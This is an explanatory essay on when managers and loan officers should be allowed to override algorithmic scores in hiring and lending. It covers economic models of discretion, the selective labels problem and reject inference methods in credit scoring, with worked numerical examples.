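# Manager and Loan-Officer Discretion Against Algorithmic Screening in Hiring and Lending

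## How scores and human overrides work in hiring and lending

Many employers and lenders give each applicant a score, a number or grade that ranks applicants by how well they are likely to work or how likely they are to repay. An employer's score usually comes from a pre-employment test, and a lender's comes from a statistical model that uses credit records and the application form. Many firms let a manager or loan officer decide against what the score or automated system recommends. Such a decision is an *override*, and the authority to make it is *discretion*. The dispute is over whether, and under what conditions, overrides improve hiring and lending decisions.

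Scoring is common in both hiring and lending. *Selecting Applicants* (Frankel, 2019), an economic model of hiring, cites a Wall Street Journal report that 57% of US employers gave applicants such tests in 2013, up from 26% in 2001. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, says in its handbook for bank examiners, *Retail Lending* (2021), that consumer lenders try to automate as much of the approval process as they can.

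### From job application to offer

Someone applying for a call-centre job, for example, fills in an online form with her education and past jobs, then takes a test, and software turns her answers into a score. The first person to see the score is usually a *recruiter*, who handles the early stages of hiring for many vacancies at once. A low score may end the application. Frankel notes press reports that at many companies, nobody reads the CVs of applicants who do badly on the test or invites them to an interview. At other firms, the recruiter may send a low scorer forward anyway, which is the first chance for a person to override the score.

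The *hiring manager*, who runs the team with the vacancy and will usually supervise whoever gets the job, then interviews the shortlisted applicants and chooses among them, often with the test results to hand. In some firms the recruiter only arranges interviews, but in others the recruiter decides which applicants reach the manager, so even a manager with full discretion chooses from a list the recruiter has already cut down.

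### From loan application to credit decision

More people handle a loan application. It often begins with a *loan officer*, who brings in customers and looks after them. The OCC's *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026) lists loan officers among a bank's customer-facing staff, separately from underwriters. Some banks call them account officers or relationship managers. The application may also come through a *broker*, an outside party who finds borrowers and offers their applications to several lenders, typically for a fee that depends on the size of the loan. Car dealers play a similar role for buyers who need financing.

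The lender's system scores the applicant's information and applies the lender's rules, regardless of who collected the information. The OCC handbook names four possible results: automatic approval, automatic decline, recommended approval and recommended decline. The system approves or declines most applications for unsecured loans automatically, without a human decision. Applications with a recommended result generally go to an *underwriter*, a staff member who assesses them using written guidelines, a process called *manual underwriting*. The underwriter's job is to judge the risk, including whether the income is real and will last and what the collateral is worth, rather than to win the customer. Loans secured by a house or car usually get some manual review whatever the result, because somebody has to consider the value of the property.

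Banks limit how much an underwriter or anyone else may approve alone, either in dollars or as a share of the bank's capital. Decisions on larger loans can pass to a *credit committee*, a group of senior staff who decide jointly.

Some lenders use *hybrid review* for every application, meaning that a person makes the final decision after seeing a model's recommendation. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small business owners this way. Its customer officers help applicants complete the form. An AI model adds more than 20,000 variables from credit registries, data vendors and consumption records, then produces a report that recommends approval or denial and proposes an amount, interest rate and term, even when it recommends denial. The company randomly assigns the case to a loan officer, who talks online with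 the applicant and the customer officer for about half an hour. The loan officer then makes the final decision on approval, amount, interest rate and term, and has to write down the reasons. Human experts made the decisions until 2020, and the AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company brought people back after regulators capped its interest rates at 24%, which limited how much more it could charge risky borrowers, and as competition pushed it towards a wider range of clients.

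Job titles can be misleading. The Zhejiang company's "loan officers" do what an American bank would call underwriting, while its customer officers do the work of an American loan officer. In judging an override, the title of the person who makes it matters less than whether that person also gains from bringing in the business.

### Cutoffs and the two kinds of override

A *cutoff* is the score or ratio at which the recommended decision changes. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another US bank supervisor, explains how a bank sets one in *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of its credit card manual with text dating from March 2007. The bank weighs the revenue from approving more people against the cost of the extra accounts that go bad. It may set different cutoffs for different groups of customers. It may also use a band and send everyone whose score falls inside it to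 a person.

In hiring, a cutoff may be a minimum test score, but employers often rank applicants instead. If twenty people apply for three vacancies, the cutoff is in effect the third-highest score, which depends on who applies.

A *low-side override* accepts an applicant whom the score would reject. For example, an underwriter might approve a borrower who scores 640 against a cutoff of 660 after learning that the missed payments date from a hospital stay. A hiring manager might take on someone with a poor test result because a former colleague vouched for her. A *high-side override* rejects an applicant whom the score would accept. An underwriter might turn down a borrower who scores 720 after hearing that his employer is about to close, or a hiring manager might reject the top scorer on a test for being rude at the interview. Lenders generally make high-side overrides after discovering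 something unfavourable, according to the FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024).

Bank supervisors measure high-side and low-side overrides separately, each as a share of the applicants who could have received that kind of override. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 700 score at or above the cutoff and 300 score below it. If the bank declines 35 of the 700, its high-side override rate is 5%. If it approves 30 of the 300, its low-side rate is 10%. The overall override rate, 65 out of 1,000, is 6.5%, which doesn't show that the low-side rate is twice the high-side rate.

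A lender can approve one more borrower without turning another away, but when an employer has a fixed number of vacancies, a manager who picks a lower-ranked applicant (a low-side override) also passes over a higher-ranked one (a high-side override). A single hiring choice then counts as both. After a low-side override, the firm can check how the employee or loan turned out, but it has no outcome to check after a high-side one. This is one form of the selective labels problem, in which firms see outcomes only for the people they accepted.

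### What does not count as an override

Several other events look like overrides in a firm's files. A *referral* only moves a case from the system to a person, and if the underwriter follows the system's recommendation, there is no override. When a score falls in a band where the system makes no recommendation, there is arguably nothing to override, but a bank that calculates its override rate from a single cutoff will still count some of those decisions.

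A *policy exception* breaks one of the firm's rules, which may be unrelated to the score. Suppose a bank lends no more than 90% of a car's value. If an officer with the proper authority lends the full price to a borrower with an excellent score, the loan is an exception but not an override of the score. The same is true when an employer waives its degree requirement for the applicant who did best on the test. The two terms are not used consistently, however. The FDIC chapter on scoring defines overrides as exceptions outside the bank's scoring parameters, so figures from two banks may not count the same thing. Lenders also make counteroffers, such as a smaller loan, and run second reviews of applications they have declined. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* lists both, along with overrides, as ways subjective judgement may re-enter a scored decision.

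Changing a score's inputs is harder to detect than overriding the score, because a person can get the decision she wants while the file shows that she followed the score. The FDIC's 2005 article *Fair Lending Implications of Credit Scoring Systems* treats data entry and overrides as separate places where discrimination can enter. In one example, a lender counts bonuses and overtime as income for white applicants but only base salary for Hispanic applicants. The system correctly processes the figures it is given but produces a discriminatory result.

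Some judgement over inputs is unavoidable. Credit reports do not always show the monthly payment on a debt, and according to the OCC handbook, many banks assume it is between 1.5% and 2.5% of the balance. For a borrower who owes $10,000 on credit cards and earns $4,000 a month, using the higher figure instead of the lower one adds $100 to the assumed monthly payment and 2.5 percentage points to the ratio of debt payments to income. That can be enough to move an applicant across a cutoff even when everyone acts in good faith. Whether loan officers and brokers also alter inputs on purpose is a separate empirical question.

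### Hard and soft information

The usual defence of discretion is that people can use information that a formula cannot. *Hard information* consists of facts that a firm can record as numbers and others can check, such as a test result, years of experience or payment history. *Soft information* is knowledge that is difficult to record or verify, such as a manager's impression of an interview or a loan officer's sense that a borrower is honest.

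An impression can be expressed as a number and still be soft information. In *Information*, a survey of hard and soft information in finance, Liberti and Petersen (2018) point out that anyone can rate a borrower's honesty from one to three, but the rating is hard only if your three means the same as mine. By that test, an interviewer's four out of five for "fit" is still soft. One person can collect hard information and another can use it to decide, because nothing important is lost when it is passed on. With soft information, the collector often has to make the decision too, since she may not know which details matter until then. Liberti and Petersen treat the distinction as a continuum, and information can move along it. For example, nineteenth-century credit bureaus turned local gossip about merchants into standard ratings that distant suppliers could use, but lost some of the context.

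Soft information is a problem for employers and banks because they cannot audit it. In Frankel's model, the firm sees every test result, but only the manager observes the soft signal, and nobody can verify it afterwards. A manager who says "she impressed me" may be reporting a real insight or hiding a favour.

### Three explanations for the same override

An underwriter may approve an applicant who scores below the cutoff because she has relevant information that the score leaves out. The FDIC manual calls this an informational override, and it is the case where discretion should help the firm.

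A manager or loan officer who overrides a score may be mistaken. People give too much weight to a vivid detail, distrust a model that predicts better than they do, or decide carelessly when tired. The FDIC uses the term "intuitional override" for a decision based on judgement rather than the scoring model, whether or not the judgement was good.

Another possibility is an *agency problem*, where what the decision maker prefers or is rewarded for conflicts with what the firm wants. The OCC booklet of 2026 gives the standard example: loan officers who are paid by the volume of loans they make may accept lower-quality loans to meet their targets. A hiring manager earns no such commission but may favour friends or people she would enjoy having around.

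More than one explanation can apply to the same manager. Frankel imagines a manager who is skilled at judging social skills but also overrates their importance on the job. Her choices contain both real information and a distortion, and a firm that took away her discretion would lose both. In his model, a single "bias" term covers any gap between what the manager values and what the firm values, which makes sense if the only aim is to decide how much discretion to give her. A firm that wants to close the gap also needs to know its source, since feedback may correct a mistaken belief but will do little about a gap caused by a bonus scheme.

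Researchers cannot observe motives, so they look for circumstances in which one explanation is more likely than the others. Chen and colleagues use loan officers' written comments, such as remarks about family support or the explanation of a lawsuit, as a sign of soft information. Their signs of agency problems are whether the officer shares a home town with the borrower and whether the officer has approved fewer loans than colleagues. Their signs of error are decisions made in peak hours or around national holidays, and requests for hard information that the AI has already processed. These choices are reasonable, but none isolates a single explanation. For example, an officer from the borrower's home town may be doing him a favour, but may also know more about him.

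### Tenure, default and profit

Judging whether an override was right requires a measured outcome. Studies of hiring often use *tenure*, the length of time a new employee stays. Payroll records cover everyone the firm hires and measure tenure the same way for every manager, and tenure matters to firms that spend heavily on recruitment and training. However, it does not measure how well someone works, since a good employee may leave early for a better job and a poor one may stay for years. The manager who made the override may also decide whether to dismiss the employee, and she has a reason to be patient with someone she chose.

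Lenders usually measure outcomes by *default*, or by some degree of late payment that stands in for it. For borrowers with good credit, banks normally class an account as bad if payment is 90 days late or the bank has written off the debt, but the FDIC notes that definitions vary from bank to bank. Under this measure, a borrower who stops paying one month before the end of a small loan counts the same as one who never makes a payment on a large loan, and any interest paid is ignored. Credit scores have a similar limit, since they are good at predicting the probability of default but generally not the size of the loss.

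*Profit* counts both losses and interest. Chen and colleagues calculate the profit on each loan under the officer's terms, subtract the profit they estimate the AI's terms would have produced, and divide by the amount lent. An officer can therefore do better than the AI by changing the amount or the rate, as well as by approving an applicant the AI would have rejected. The profit under the AI's terms has to be estimated because nobody observed how the same borrower would have behaved with a different loan. The calculation also covers only approved loans, so an officer who wisely turned down an applicant the AI had recommended gets no credit for it.

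Whether an override counts as a good decision can depend on the measure used. An underwriter who approves a borrower below the cutoff at a high interest rate may raise both defaults and profits. If the score predicts default and the lender cares about profit, she may be right to override it often. The San Francisco Fed similarly says that frequent overrides suggest a mismatch between the scoring system and the lender's policies or objectives, in which case the score may need correcting.

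## Economic models of when a firm should let people overrule a score

A firm that counts its overrides learns how often managers disagree with the score, but not why. Economists have used simple models to work out what else the firm needs to know before giving managers more or less discretion.

### Information, bias and exceptions

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, model a firm that hires a fixed share of its applicants and has a test that sorts them into two groups: green applicants, who are better on average, and yellow ones. A manager sees the results, interviews people and chooses. Her payoff from hiring someone is

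U = (1 − k)a + kb

where a is the applicant's value to the firm, b is anything else that makes the manager want to hire that person, and k is the weight she puts on b. A manager with k = 0 wants exactly what the firm wants. With k = 1, she ignores the firm's interests completely. The b term covers both favouritism and honest mistakes, which the model treats alike because in either case b is unrelated to how good the applicant really is.

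The manager cannot observe *a* directly. Her interview gives her a private signal, *s* = *a* + error, and a smaller typical error means better information. The firm doesn't see *s* or *b* and doesn't know *k*.

An exception is a low-side override in which the manager hires a yellow applicant over a green one. A manager with better information makes more exceptions, because a precise signal outweighs the test more often than a vague one does. A manager with a stronger bias also makes more exceptions, because the test predicts a, and she cares less about a. More bias worsens the firm's hires at any given level of information. Better information improves them if the manager is unbiased, but it might not if she is biased. A biased manager already hires too many yellow applicants, and a sharper signal makes her rely on the test even less, so the firm may lose more from the extra exceptions than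 it gains from her better judgement.

An invented example shows why the number of exceptions is a poor guide to how well managers choose. Suppose a firm has one green and one yellow applicant for each job, and expects the green applicant to stay 110 days and the yellow one 98. (Hoffman and colleagues found this 12-day gap between green and yellow hires who had left their jobs.) An informed manager learns in the interview whether the yellow applicant will stay 30 days longer than expected (128 days) or 30 days less (68 days), which are equally likely. She hires the yellow applicant in the first case and the green one in the second, so her hires stay (128 + 110)/2 = 119 days on average. Another manager learns nothing in the interview but also picks the yellow applicant half the time, for irrelevant reasons. Her hires stay (98 + 110)/2 = 104 days on average.

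| How the manager chooses | Share of overrides | Average stay |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the test | 0% | 110 days |
| Overrides only on good information | 50% | 119 days |
| Overrides for irrelevant reasons | 50% | 104 days |
| Is informed, but also hires one in five of the bad yellow applicants | 60% | 114.8 days |

The informed and uninformed managers have the same override rate. If a share p of managers are informed, the firm gains from allowing overrides when 119p + 104(1 − p) is more than 110, or when p exceeds 40%. The information also has to be strong enough to change the decision. If the interview could move the yellow applicant's figure by only 10 days, the best possible result would be 108, and an unbiased manager would never override.

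Hoffman and colleagues built the model to interpret company records. If one manager makes more exceptions than another and gets worse hires from similar applicants, she must be biased or mistaken. An unbiased manager would make more exceptions only if she were better informed, and then her hires would be better. But the firm may still benefit from letting a biased or mistaken manager overrule the test. The manager in the last row of the table makes more exceptions than the purely informed manager and gets worse results, but her hires still stay almost five days longer than those chosen by the test alone.

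However good a manager's information is, the firm does better with no discretion than with full discretion if she is biased enough. But in the model, "no discretion" means hiring green applicants at random. A firm could forbid exceptions and still let the manager choose among the green applicants, which would use some of her information. Hoffman and colleagues accept that the best policy may lie between the two extremes and suggest limiting the number of exceptions.

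### Frankel's minimum average score

Frankel's *Selecting Applicants* (2021) looks for the best rule between full discretion and none. The test can have many possible scores rather than two, and the manager values each applicant according to the applicant's quality plus her own bias. If she likes two people with the same score equally, the firm cannot tell them apart, even if one is excellent and the other is her friend. Her favourites are still better on average than other applicants with the same score, at least under the normal distributions that Frankel uses for his main results. The firm should therefore let her choose among people with equal scores, but give her preferences less weight when comparing people with different scores.

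How much the firm should discount her enthusiasm depends on how much of it reflects information. Let η be the variance that her private signal creates in her beliefs about the quality of applicants with the same score, and let σ² be the variance of her bias. One extra point of enthusiasm then indicates η/(η + σ²) extra points of quality. If the two variances are equal, the firm should count each extra point of enthusiasm as half a point of quality.

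The best rule sets an acceptance rate for each score so that the marginal applicant, the weakest one the manager would still hire, is equally good at every score. If the marginal hire were better among high scorers than among low scorers, the firm would gain by hiring one more high scorer and one fewer low scorer. With normal distributions, the acceptance rate rises in an S-shaped curve from near zero at very low scores to near one at very high scores.

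Frankel illustrates this with a firm that hires half its applicants. Under a flat curve, the manager accepts about 69% of applicants who score one standard deviation above the average and 31% of those one standard deviation below it. Under a steep curve, she accepts nearly everyone at the higher score and almost no one at the lower. Her hires score, on average, 0.36 standard deviations above the applicant mean under the flat curve and 0.76 under the steep one. Hiring strictly by score would give about 0.80, so the steep curve leaves her very little discretion.

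A manager with full discretion would also hire more high scorers than low scorers, but her curve would be too flat. Frankel's formulas imply that the firm's curve should be steeper than hers by a factor of 1 + σ²/η, or twice as steep when the variances are equal. Weaker information lowers η and stronger bias raises σ², and the firm wants a steeper curve in both cases. A less informed manager also wants to rely more on the test, but a more biased manager wants a flatter curve.

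Information is also useless to the firm if the manager doesn't act on it. *Selecting Applicants* assumes she knows how to interpret her own signal, but people can trust their judgement too much or too little. *Confidence and Organizations* (2026) compares these errors in a general model of delegation. The firm can benefit from delegating to someone who is extremely overconfident, but never from delegating to someone who is both extremely underconfident and biased on average, because it would get the bias without enough of the information.

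Setting a separate acceptance rate for every score would be cumbersome, but a firm can get the same result by letting the manager hire anyone she likes as long as the average score of her hires meets a minimum. If the minimum is 70, she has to balance a hire who scored 50 with, say, one who scored 90 or two who scored 80. The further a candidate falls below 70, the more she has to offset, so she will hire low scorers only if she likes them a lot. Nobody has to review her reasons. If the only results are green and yellow, a minimum average just caps the number of yellow hires, but with finer scores it has the advantage of treating a 69 differently from a 40.

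The two rules are exactly equivalent only when the pool of applicants is very large. With a smaller pool, a firm could group the scores and let the manager accept, for example, nobody below 25, 10% of those from 25 to 50, 25% of those from 50 to 75, and half of those above 75. Frankel simulated pools of 12 to 96 applicants in which the firm hired a third. Both rules achieved a large share of the best possible result, and the minimum-average rule did better than the grouped rule.

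### When the firm doesn't know its manager

The analysis so far assumes, unrealistically, that the firm knows how informed and how biased the manager is. Frankel finds that a firm that doesn't know this should still, under certain conditions on its beliefs, set a minimum average score and let managers exceed it. Managers with good information or strong biases will hire right at the minimum. Those with poor information and little bias will choose a higher average because they know they learn little from their interviews.

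A firm should leave this choice open when it is unsure how well informed its managers are. If it knows that and is unsure only about their bias, it should require the same average from all of them. A manager who wants more low scorers than her colleagues must then be more biased, so the firm has reason to refuse. If the firm is unsure about both, it cannot tell whether a manager at the minimum is well informed or biased, so it has to set the minimum at a level that is right on average for all the managers who end up there.

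The firm also has to commit to the minimum average score it sets. When a manager chooses an average above the minimum, the firm would like to require a higher one, since even a mildly biased manager relies on the test a little less than the firm wants. If she expects this, she will choose a different average. A similar problem arises if the firm tries to learn about her from her record. In Frankel's model, the firm can work out both her information and her bias from the average score and average quality of her past hires, but only if she chose them without knowing that the firm would use them to set her future discretion. He suggests pooling data from many managers instead and adjusting the minimum until the quality of hires stops improving.

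The firm can also hide the test results until the manager has rated every applicant. Honest ratings should correlate with the scores to a degree that the firm can predict, and if she distorts them while keeping the same spread, the correlation falls. The firm can threaten to hire at random if the ratings don't fit the expected pattern. In Frankel's model with a manager of known type, this gives the firm the best result possible with her information. However, the firm must know exactly what honest ratings would look like, and few employers could claim to know that.

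*Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a decision maker who knows only which circumstances are possible, not how likely they are. The agent always wants a higher level than she does, as a loan officer might when setting the size of a loan. If her rule has to be predictable, she can do little better than choose between full discretion and a fixed decision. She does better by letting chance partly determine how often and how far the agent may depart from the default. A bank might find it hard to explain that randomness to customers.

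### Discretion as a reason to find things out

In the models of Hoffman and colleagues and of Frankel, the manager gets her private signal without effort. In practice, interviewing applicants properly or getting to know a borrower's business takes work, and people are less likely to do it if they expect a rule or a superior to overrule them.

Stein (2002), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, asks how a bank's structure affects the work of learning about borrowers. His example is a loan officer in Little Rock who learns which local business owners are honest and prudent but cannot prove it to anyone else. If he runs his own small bank, he can always act on what he learns. If he works for a large bank, head office may decide that prospects are better in Tulsa and move the money there, which wastes his research.

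Some of Stein's illustrative returns show the size of the effect. Suppose the officer has two dollars and two projects, each equally likely to be good or bad. A good project earns 10 cents on one dollar or 19 cents on two, and a bad one earns 5 cents on one dollar. If he knows nothing, he puts a dollar in each. Half the time, one is good and the other is bad, and knowing which is which lets him put both dollars in the good one and earn 19 cents rather than 15. His research is therefore worth 2 cents on average. Suppose head office then takes his money whenever Tulsa's projects are both good and his are not both good. Tulsa has two good projects a quarter of the time, so the value of his research falls to 1.5 cents, and he will do less of it.

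The result reverses with hard information. An officer who can prove that his projects are good may get more money from head office, so he works harder than he would in an independent bank. But Stein shows that when officers can choose what to collect, they may produce well-documented reports with little useful information, because only documented facts win them a larger budget. By the same reasoning, a lender that demands written proof for every override may get better-documented files but less of the soft information that overrides were meant to capture.

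Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, find that the risk of being overruled discourages effort whether information is hard or soft. They distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, actual control over the decision. A boss who has the right to decide but knows little about the case will usually approve whatever her subordinate recommends, so the subordinate has the real authority. In hybrid review, a loan officer who has the final say but always accepts the model's recommendation has formal authority but no real authority.

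In their model, the subordinate's effort makes it more likely that he finds the project he prefers, which gives him a private benefit b (not the bias term in the hiring model). The boss is informed with probability E and chooses for herself when she is, so his expected reward for finding the project is only (1 − E)b. If she is informed 60% of the time, his incentive is 40% of what it would be if she never interfered. Giving him formal authority makes him work harder, but the boss loses control over projects that suit him and not her. She may benefit from having too many subordinates to supervise, because they can then trust her not to interfere.

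Aghion and Tirole advise a boss who is already very well informed to keep control, because she has little to gain from her subordinate's effort. Similarly, the more accurate a score is, the less a firm loses if its managers stop looking for more information. With a weaker score, tight limits on overrides may partly cause the bad exceptions they are meant to prevent. In the example with green and yellow applicants, overrides benefited the firm only if more than 40% of managers were informed. If managers stop preparing for interviews because the firm rejects most of their exceptions, the informed share may fall below 40%, and the firm will then find that their exceptions are bad.

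### Fixed numbers and pay for results

Both hiring models assume a fixed number of hires. This assumption is fairly realistic for the recruiters in Hoffman and colleagues' data, since a manager at the testing company told them that recruiters always have targets for filling vacancies. It is a poor assumption for lending, because a bank has no fixed number of loans to make, and a loan officer on commission is biased about how many loans she approves as well as which ones.

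A minimum average score would not stop a loan officer from approving bad loans. Suppose a bank requires an average credit score of 700. An officer who approves ten borrowers with scores of 740 has 400 points to spare, enough to approve four more at 600. In a month with many strong applicants, she could make more bad loans than usual and still comply. A lender that used Frankel's rule would also need to limit the number of loans or bar approvals below a certain score. Employers have a milder version of the problem. A minimum that suits a normal month may be too strict when the applicants are weak, and Frankel suggests adjusting it to the scores of the people who apply.

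The other assumption is that the firm cannot pay managers according to how their choices turn out. Frankel rules out such payments entirely. Hoffman and colleagues allow that incentives may be one reason a manager cares about a, but they treat k as given. According to their contact at the testing company, recruiters often have targets for short-term tenure, such as the share of new employees who stay 90 days.

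Aghion and Tirole extend their model to include a bonus that the subordinate receives when the project is profitable for the boss. Even a modest bonus makes him work harder. If it is worth more to him than his private benefit, he also recommends the project that is best for her. Because the boss keeps less of the profit and can expect more from his work, she has less reason to investigate, so he gains real authority. In their model, pay for results and discretion go together, and a firm that can measure results well can allow more overrides. But the measure has to match what the firm wants. A bonus for hires who stay 90 days gives a recruiter no incentive to choose people who will stay longer.

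## The missing outcomes of rejected applicants

A firm can reward good results only if it sees them. It can see how an applicant turns out after a low-side override, when a manager or loan officer accepts someone the algorithm would reject, but not after a high-side override, when they reject someone it would accept. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same gap in bail decisions, where only a defendant whom the judge releases can fail to return to court. A lender that judges its officers by defaults on the loans they approved will miss all their bad refusals, so an officer can protect her record by rejecting any doubtful applicant.

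Rejected applicants, whose outcomes are unknown, often make up most of the data. *Hidden Tails* (2026) analyses the 2012 records of the online lender LendingClub, in which 53,367 loans have a known outcome and 337,277 rejected applications have none. The recorded amounts are not quite comparable either, because the records give the amount requested for a rejected application, but for a loan they give the amount issued, which the credit department may have reduced.

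Employers miss outcomes at several stages of hiring. The firm in *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) recorded every applicant's demographics, but it learned whether applicants were good enough for an offer only if it interviewed them. If a new screening algorithm picks someone the firm never interviewed, nobody can check whether that person would have earned an offer. Employers occasionally observe an outcome later, as when firms in Hoffman and colleagues' data hired applicants they had earlier passed over.

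Models trained on past decisions lack outcomes for rejected applicants, which sometimes skews their predictions in unexpected ways. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) consider a hiring manager who holds Black applicants to a higher standard than white ones. The manager hires few Black applicants, but those hired have met the higher standard. A model trained on the firm's employees will then predict higher productivity for Black applicants, and the more biased the manager was, the higher the prediction.

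### Three verdicts on the same overrides

Suppose 1,000 people with scores below a lender's cutoff apply for loans. Officers approve 100 of them, and 8% of those default. Across all the lender's approved loans, 3% default. Of the 900 people the officers refused, 12% would have defaulted, although the lender doesn't know this. The lender breaks even on loans of this kind if 7% default.

| Comparison | Default rate | The officers' 8% looks |
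|---|---|---|
| All approved loans | 3% | Poor |
| Applicants the officers refused | 12% | Skilled |
| Break-even point | 7% | Unprofitable |

The first comparison is unfair to the officers, because most approved borrowers had scores above the cutoff and were safer to begin with. The second measures the officers' skill. Of the 1,000 low scorers, 8 + 108 = 116 would have defaulted, so 100 approvals chosen at random would have produced between 11 and 12 defaults on average, and the officers had 8. This is also the only one of the three comparisons that the lender cannot make from its own records. The third tests whether the overrides made money. They did not, because the officers had useful information, but not enough to make lending to this group profitable.

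Even so, the lender may do better to make officers stricter than to ban overrides. Suppose the officers felt sure about 50 of the borrowers, of whom 3 defaulted (6%), and hesitated over the other 50, of whom 5 defaulted (10%). The first 50 loans were profitable, and stricter officers would have made only those. Conversely, overrides that default at 6% on average look profitable as a group, but the ones officers were least sure about may be losing money. To decide whether officers should be stricter or more lenient, a lender has to compare the default risk of the *marginal* applicant, whom officers are only just willing to approve, with the break-even point. The average default rate is a poor guide to that risk.

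### Reject inference as lenders practise it

Lenders faced this problem when building scorecards, long before anyone called it selective labels. A score has to rank everyone who applies, but the lender can fit it only to the people it accepted. *Reject inference* estimates the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. MathWorks, whose software lenders can use to build scorecards, describes five steps: fit a model to the accepted applicants, use it to infer how the rejected ones would have performed, combine the two groups, fit a new scorecard to the combined data, and validate it. The methods differ mainly in the second step. The crudest method labels every rejected applicant bad. *Extrapolation* scores rejected applicants with the model for accepted applicants and labels those past a certain threshold bad.

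*Reweighting*, also called augmentation, makes accepted applicants stand in for similar rejected ones. *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2002) describes the usual procedure. The analyst first models who got accepted, then sorts applicants into bands by that model's score. If a band has A accepted and R rejected applicants, each accepted one gets a weight of (A + R)/A. The weight is 1.25 in a band with 80 accepted and 20 rejected applicants, and 5 if those numbers are reversed. The analyst then fits the model that predicts default to the weighted accepted applicants.

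Reweighting works only if accepted and rejected people in the same band would default equally often. If the 1,000 low scorers above form one band, each of the 100 approved borrowers gets a weight of 10, so their 8 defaults become 80, when the true figure is 116. The error comes entirely from the officers' skill. The better they are at spotting good borrowers for reasons not in the file, the more reweighting underestimates defaults among the people they refused. Without any overrides, there would be no accepted applicants below the cutoff to reweight, and where acceptances are rare, the weights become extreme. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) re-examined German bank data in which one accepted applicant had a weight of 307.

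*Parcelling* allows for the possibility that rejected applicants default more often than accepted applicants with similar scores. The analyst sorts the rejected applicants into score bands, raises the default rate of accepted applicants in each band by some factor, and randomly labels that share of the band's rejected applicants as bad. In the example, a factor of 1.5 raises the rate from 8% to 12%, so the analyst labels 108 of the 900 rejected applicants as bad, which is the correct number. But the analyst could not have determined from the lender's records that the factor should be 1.5 rather than 1.1 or 3.

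*Selection models*, which go back to the economist James Heckman's work in 1979, try to estimate that factor. The analyst writes down two equations at once:

accept if w + u > 0

default if x + v > 0

Here w and x are the parts of each decision or outcome that recorded facts explain, and u and v are everything else. If officers approve people whose unrecorded qualities make them safer, u and v are negatively correlated, and the model uses that correlation to correct the predictions for rejected applicants. But nobody observes v for people with low u, so the standard model assumes that u and v follow a joint normal distribution. The model is more reliable if some recorded fact affects acceptance but not default, such as a staff shortage at the branch that week. If the officers' soft information doesn't follow the assumed pattern, the correction can make the predictions less accurate.

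### Hand and Henley's objection

Hand and Henley (1993), in *Can reject inference ever work?*, raised a problem that applies to all of these methods. Among applicants with the same recorded facts,

P(default) = P(default | accepted) × P(accepted) + P(default | rejected) × P(rejected)

For the low scorers in the example, this is 8% × 10% + 12% × 90% = 11.6%. The lender knows the 8%, 10% and 90%, but not the 12%.

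Crook and Banasik explain why it is hard to estimate the default rate of rejected applicants from data on accepted ones. If acceptance depended only on facts the new model includes, accepted and rejected applicants with the same facts would default equally often. A model fitted to accepted applicants would then already give the right probabilities, leaving reject inference nothing to correct. If acceptance also depended on something that predicts default but is missing from the new model, the two rates would differ, and the lender could not tell from its data by how much. The lender can restore a variable that the new model dropped from the old scorecard, but it cannot do the same with an officer's impression of the applicant. Reject inference therefore needs either an additional assumption or more data.

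In principle, a lender can still learn about rejected applicants' default risk by using what statisticians call a *shadow variable*, a recorded fact that predicts default but played no part in the acceptance decision. If that fact is more common among rejected applicants than among accepted ones who are otherwise alike, the reason must be that the rejected ones were likelier to default. In 2013, Bücker and two co-authors applied this idea to 9,780 applications to the German bank, which had accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. Their shadow variable was the number of months an applicant had lived at the current address.

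In Bücker's re-examination, time at the address had almost no effect on acceptance, as the method requires, but it also barely predicted default. The original estimate implied that the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for a good borrower than for a bad one. He now gives a range of 1.6 to about 630,000 times. None of the other 12 characteristics would have worked better, and he found no usable candidate in LendingClub's much larger 2014 records.

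He argues that this was bound to happen. A scorecard built to predict default uses every fact that helps, so whatever it leaves out is useless for prediction, at least in the form the scorecard could have used. If the youngest and oldest borrowers are both risky but the scorecard can only treat risk as rising or falling steadily with age, age may still have predictive value that the scorecard misses. Overrides do not help, because they make acceptance depend on even more factors.

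### Tests of reject inference

*Reject Inference* (2025) notes that some credit scorers attribute any gain from reject inference to chance, while others report moderate improvements. Only lenders that have accepted applicants they would normally refuse can settle the question, and few lenders have done this.

Crook and Banasik had data from a lender that, for a period in 1997, accepted virtually everyone who applied for a credit product and recorded whom its scorecard would have turned down. They measured accuracy by the *AUC*, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A model fitted only to applicants the scorecard would have accepted reached 0.782 when tested on all applicants. A model fitted to everyone reached 0.784, so including the applicants the scorecard would have rejected barely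 improved accuracy. Reweighting lowered the AUC to 0.777. Extrapolation, which they tested separately, proved "both useless and harmless".

However, the scorecard's decisions in that data could not be overridden, which makes it an easy case. Crook and Banasik then built an artificial accept-or-reject rule using some variables that they withheld from the default model, partly to imitate overriding. When the rule accepted only the safest fifth of applicants, reweighting clearly worsened the model's predictions, lowering the AUC from 0.782 to 0.737.

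In the same experiment, the model built on the safest fifth of applicants classified 89% of accepted applicants correctly but only 70% of all applicants, so a lender that tested it only on accepted applicants would badly overestimate its accuracy. Most of the accuracy that could be recovered came from knowing the overall share of bad borrowers and moving the cutoff accordingly, rather than from improving the score.

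Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, repeated the exercise with modern methods on small loans in Spain. Their data came from the lender Monedo, where three of them had worked, and included 1,967 loans approved at random. Of those, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had approved normally. The last row of the table shows results for their own method, which ignores rejected applicants who look very different from accepted ones or almost the same as them. Among the rest, it labels only those it can classify with confidence.

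| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Bad loans if the lender approves the safest 20–40% |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all of them bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
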